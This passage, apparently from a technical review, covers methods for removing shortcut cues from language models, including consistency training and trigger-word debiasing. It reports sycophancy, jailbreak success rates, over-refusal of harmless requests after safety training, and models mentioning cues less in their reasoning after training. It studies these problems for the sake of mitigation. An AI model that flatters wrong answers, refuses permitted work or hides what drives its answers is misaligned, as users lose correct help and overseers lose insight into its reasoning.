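| With "Please" | Original: "Please sort these people from youngest to oldest" → Ana, Ben, Cal | Added: "Please sort these people from oldest to youngest" → Cal, Ben, Ana |
| Without "Please" | Added: "Sort these people from youngest to oldest" → Ana, Ben, Cal | Original: "Sort these people from oldest to youngest" → Cal, Ben, Ana |

The model must give the same response to the two prompts in each column, which differ only in the cue, and different responses to the two prompts in each row, which differ only in meaning.

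On the original prompts, a model that uses only "Please" can have zero loss. If we add the polite request without "Please", prompts that lack the word lead to both answers equally often. The model's loss on the first name then averages at least ln 2 over those two prompts, or 0.46 over all three. "Please" still predicts youngest first whenever it appears. Once we add the fourth prompt, the other request with "Please", the word no longer helps predict the answer, and the minimum average loss rises to 0.69. A model that uses the requested order can have zero loss on all three sets of prompts.

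In the earlier two-feature model, an equal mix of all four combinations of the two features would keep the cue's weight at zero, because the examples that raise it and lower it cancel out. A few prompts that separate wording from meaning may not be enough in a large dataset, since a model can memorise them as exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did.

### Consistency training

Someone has to write the correct response to each added prompt. Consistency training instead uses the model's own response to a clean prompt, one without the cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two versions of this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). One aim was to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A clean prompt might ask for 2 + 2 and offer the options 5 and 4. The wrapped prompt adds the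 cue, a statement that the user likes the answer 5.

In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model first answers the clean prompt. Training then raises the probability of that response $y$ after the wrapped prompt:

$$L_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid p_{\text{wrapped}}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad y \sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid p_{\text{clean}}),$$

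where $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before training. This is context distillation with a different change to the prompt: the student sees an extra cue instead of missing an instruction, so it learns from the difference the cue makes.

Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's activations instead of its words. If $h_{\theta,l,t}(p)$ is the internal state at layer $l$ and token $t$ of prompt $p$, the loss is

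$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{l,t}\left\lVert h_{\theta,l,t}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(p_{\text{clean}}) \right\rVert^2,$$

with the clean activations held fixed. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable.

Irpan and colleagues trained on questions from three collections and tested on MMLU, with a user who suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer, in percent:

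| Model | Control | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on the unaltered questions changed by at most 2.5 points either way. On Gemini, the gain from BCT was small, and the confidence interval for ACT overlapped the control's.

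Even a model that ignored the user would not score 100%, because it would sometimes choose the suggested answer by mistake. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the unaltered questions wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time and score 87%. When the experimenters copied the clean activations into this model while it read the wrapped prompt, it scored 86%. By the same estimate, BCT removed only about 30% to 45% of the sycophantic answers, depending on the model.

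BCT and ACT also changed Gemma 3 4B in different ways. BCT moved the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer with and without a cue even as its activations for the two prompts become less similar.

Consistency training uses pairs that differ in the cue but no pairs that differ only slightly in meaning. The lack of such pairs matters more in the study's second experiment, on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. BCT lowered the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered only 73.1% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 98.1% for the control. The training data contained only requests that the model had refused in their clean form, so every target was a refusal and the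 model could lower its loss by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues note that they left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix in, and that other training settings had milder effects. They also warn that models may learn to ignore too much of the prompt, and that the method can only extend good behavior the model already shows on clean prompts.

### Stating the intended rule in words

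A developer may know the intended rule but have no examples that separate it from the cue. For such cases, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, proposed a method called Contrastive Prior Steering. The model sees each training example in three versions: by itself, after a statement of the intended rule, and after a statement of a tempting wrong rule. The correct answer is the same in all three. If the losses on that answer are $L_0$, $L_+$ and $L_-$, training minimises

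$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-).$$

Because of the minus sign, training makes the correct answer less likely after the wrong rule. In the main experiments $\gamma$ was 0.1, so this term had a tenth of the weight of the term for the intended rule.

The clearest test is an artificial task in which $f(13, 17) = 15$. The answer could come from adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second, and both rules fit all 200 training examples. The statement tells the model which number to use but not what to do with it. After training, the model gets inputs such as $f(17, 5)$, where the rules give 19 and 3, and no longer sees any statement. The examples write the first number in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so a statement can also identify the number by language. These are the accuracies of LLaMA 3.1 8B in percent:

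| Training | First number | Second number | Chinese number | English number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 34.7 |
| Intended rule added to each prompt | 54.2 | 51.6 | 56.3 | 36.8 |
| All three versions, with every loss lowered | 60.0 | 84.2 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Contrastive Prior Steering | 96.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.4 |

Putting the rule in the prompt didn't help much. Both rules give the correct answer on the training examples, so the loss didn't require the model to use the statement. With the minus sign, training raises $L_-$, which penalises a model that is told to use the second number but still reaches 15 by subtracting 2. That plausibly makes the wrong rule harder to learn, but Gao and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the effect lasts after the statements are removed.

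The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the model diagnosed patients from synthetic case notes, some of which included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time in training. When the suggestion was misleading, accuracy rose from 37.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 45.2%. Accuracy was 68.2% without a suggestion, so a misleading one still lowered it by 23 points. On the HANS items where word overlap misleads, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 47.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 45.1% to 50.3% after training on 1,000 MNLI examples. Both gains are far smaller than what McCoy and colleagues got for BERT with a large set of counterexamples.

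In the artificial task, a single counterexample such as $f(17, 5) = 19$ would rule out the wrong rule, but none of the baselines in the table includes one. The method is therefore most useful when counterexamples are hard to get. Someone must also supply the rule before training, and Gao and colleagues have not shown that the method works for long, open-ended responses.

### Trigger words and templates in safety training

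Safety training can teach a model to refuse whenever it sees a word such as "exploit", even in a harmless question about computer security. It can also make refusals depend on the chat template, so that the model answers harmful requests more often when the template is missing. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat both as shortcuts and try to remove them from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reliance on the template, which they call a formatting shortcut, is a wording shortcut because the model responds to a cue in the prompt rather than learning the form of answers.

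To find trigger words, they take a harmful request $x$ that the model refuses and mask one token $x_i$ at a time. The score of a token is how much masking it changes the average log probability of the tokens in the refusal $y$:

$$\mathrm{TSS}(x_i) = \left| \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{t \in A} \Big( \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x \text{ with } x_i \text{ masked}, \dots) - \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, \dots) \Big) \right|.$$

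Here $A$ is the set of positions in the refusal, and the dots stand for the reasoning and the earlier part of the refusal. If masking "exploit" lowers the average from −0.2 to −1.4, that word's score is 1.2. A high score doesn't prove that a word is a shortcut, because masking it may also remove what made the request harmful.

GPT-4o then receives up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens and writes a harmless request that contains them, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer. The same words now appear with both refusals and answers, so the model has to use the request's intent to decide whether to refuse. Liu and colleagues also train the model to give the same safe response when it can't attend to the template tokens.

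The table compares results, in percent, for ordinary safety training and DeShortcut-Align. The last two columns show how much lower the model's block rate for harmful requests was without the template, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Harmless refused, ordinary | Harmless refused, new | Harmful blocked, ordinary | Harmful blocked, new | Template gap, ordinary | Template gap, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
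| DeepSeek-R1 7B, fine-tuning | 48.7 | 33.7 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, reinforcement learning | 74.3 | 31.0 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, fine-tuning | 45.0 | 22.7 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, reinforcement learning | 42.3 | 20.3 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 43.0 | 27.7 | 94.8 | 88.1 | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 34.0 | 18.7 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 13.5 | 5.4 |

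Needless refusals fell a lot, especially with reinforcement learning, but 31% is still high. Although the test questions were chosen to look harmful, the 7B model refused only 1.7% of them before any safety training. The models also blocked fewer harmful requests, by 4 to 7 percentage points after fine-tuning, so some of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from refusing less in general. Liu and colleagues say that they covered only two kinds of cue, that scoring single tokens can miss cues spread over a phrase, and that the results may not carry over to much larger models.

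### Removing a cue at test time

A developer can also leave the trained model alone and edit its inputs. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create one version of each input for every value of the cue and average the model's predictions:

$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x, s)).$$

Here $\tau(x, s)$ is the input edited so that the cue has value $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability of one of two labels, and the weights $w_s$ sum to one.

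One task is to tell from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the cue. In the training data, 95% of the paralegals were women and 95% of the attorneys were men. Suppose everything in a biography apart from gender makes "paralegal" 80% likely. A model that had learned the training data perfectly would give "paralegal" a probability of 0.987 if the text said "she" and 0.174 if it said "he". Averaging the two predictions with equal weights gives 0.58, which is too low. Weighting the "she" prediction by 0.77 and the "he" prediction by 0.23 gives the correct 0.80.

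Matton and colleagues prove that the best weight for each value is its probability in the training data given the rest of the text. In the example, 77% of people with this sort of biography were women. That number can't be worked out from the two predictions alone, because they would also fit a correct answer of 0.94 if 99% of the paralegals and about 22% of the attorneys in the training data had been women. Since the best weights depend on the training distribution, Matton and colleagues conclude that they generally can't be identified from the trained model and unlabelled test data alone. Under their assumptions, equal weights give the wrong probabilities but still rank all the biographies correctly.

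They also estimate the weights from the probability the model gives to each edited text. This works better when the model was trained on the prompt as well as the answer, because its probabilities for the text then reflect the training data. Their final method, Select-CTTA, uses these estimates if they pass three checks and otherwise uses equal weights.

They tested it on six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, reversing the link between cue and label. In the second task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the cue was the user's opinion. The scores below are the chance that a model ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

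| | Maths, all tokens scored | Occupation, all tokens scored | Maths, answer scored | Occupation, answer scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the cue | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Same models with Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

Editing the inputs did about as well as balanced training data in three of the four columns and clearly worse in the other. It also helped with a cue nobody had planted. Without fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.113 on the maths task with the original inputs and 0.609 with the edited ones.

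The method needs no retraining, but it needs an editor and at least two runs of the model for every input. It has been tested only on choices between two labels, and it isn't obvious how to average several written responses. The user also has to know the cue and its possible values.

### Whether someone has to know the cue

Critics often object that all these methods remove only the cues somebody has thought of. Irpan and colleagues' method requires people to supply the clean prompts and the wrappers, and Gao and colleagues' method requires a statement of the rule. DeShortcut-Align finds trigger words automatically, but its designers had to decide to look for words and templates.

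Training against one cue sometimes helps with others. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models with BCT on questions that came with a misleading argument, then tested them on five other cues, including a suggested answer and incorrect worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B switched to the cued answer less often on average across the five, but GPT OSS 20B did not, mainly because it became more susceptible to the only cue that involved several turns of conversation.

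BCT can also make a model's reasoning less useful for discovering cues that still affect its answers. When a cue had changed the answer, both models' responses mentioned it less often after training, even if it was one of the five cues left out of training. The target responses came from prompts without the cue, so they never mentioned it, and training penalised any response that did.

Imran and colleagues' alternative trains the model to match only how often it gives the cued answer. It samples many responses to each prompt and uses reinforcement learning. If $p$ is the rate of cued answers with the cue, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the rate without it, and $T$ is 1 for a response that gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

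$$-(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p).$$

With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14, whether or not it mentions the cue. This method reduced reliance on the five other cues in both models, and on average they mentioned those cues at least as often as before. It reduced reliance on the trained cue less than BCT did. It used 64 questions instead of 2,048, but sampled 128 responses to each version of each question.

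Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. When Liu and colleagues addressed only the trigger words in their 7B model, the template gap grew from 12.8 to 14.4 points with fine-tuning and from 6.5 to 12.9 with reinforcement learning. Gradient descent would explain this, because once a trigger word no longer predicts refusals, training reduces the resulting error using the next easiest cue. Wang, Jiang and colleagues' swapped examples likewise removed one shortcut and left another. Liu and colleagues report that their full method also improved resistance to three unfamiliar types of attack, which they take as confirmation that no secondary shortcuts had replaced the old ones. The result is some evidence for this, but not confirmation, since a model could still rely on cues that those attacks leave unchanged.

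The objection applies less to pairs that differ only in meaning. The two requests that begin "Please sort these people" have the same politeness, topic, length and template, so a model that relied only on these features couldn't tell the requests apart and would have a loss of at least ln 2 on the first name. The person who writes the pair doesn't need to know which of these features the model was using.

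A comparison by Liu and colleagues gives some support to this argument. They built harmless requests around randomly chosen words from harmful ones, instead of the words with the highest scores. Needless refusals in the fine-tuned 7B model still fell from 48.7% to 35.3%, while training with the highest-scoring words reduced them to 28.0%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the triggers, although the model trained with random words also blocked fewer harmful requests (80.2% against 85.9%).

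Such pairs can't stop a model from relying on a cue in the words that change. A model could learn to put the youngest first whenever a request ends in "oldest". This rule works for all four prompts in the table but fails on "Sort these people by age, starting with the oldest". Detecting it requires rewording the request as well.
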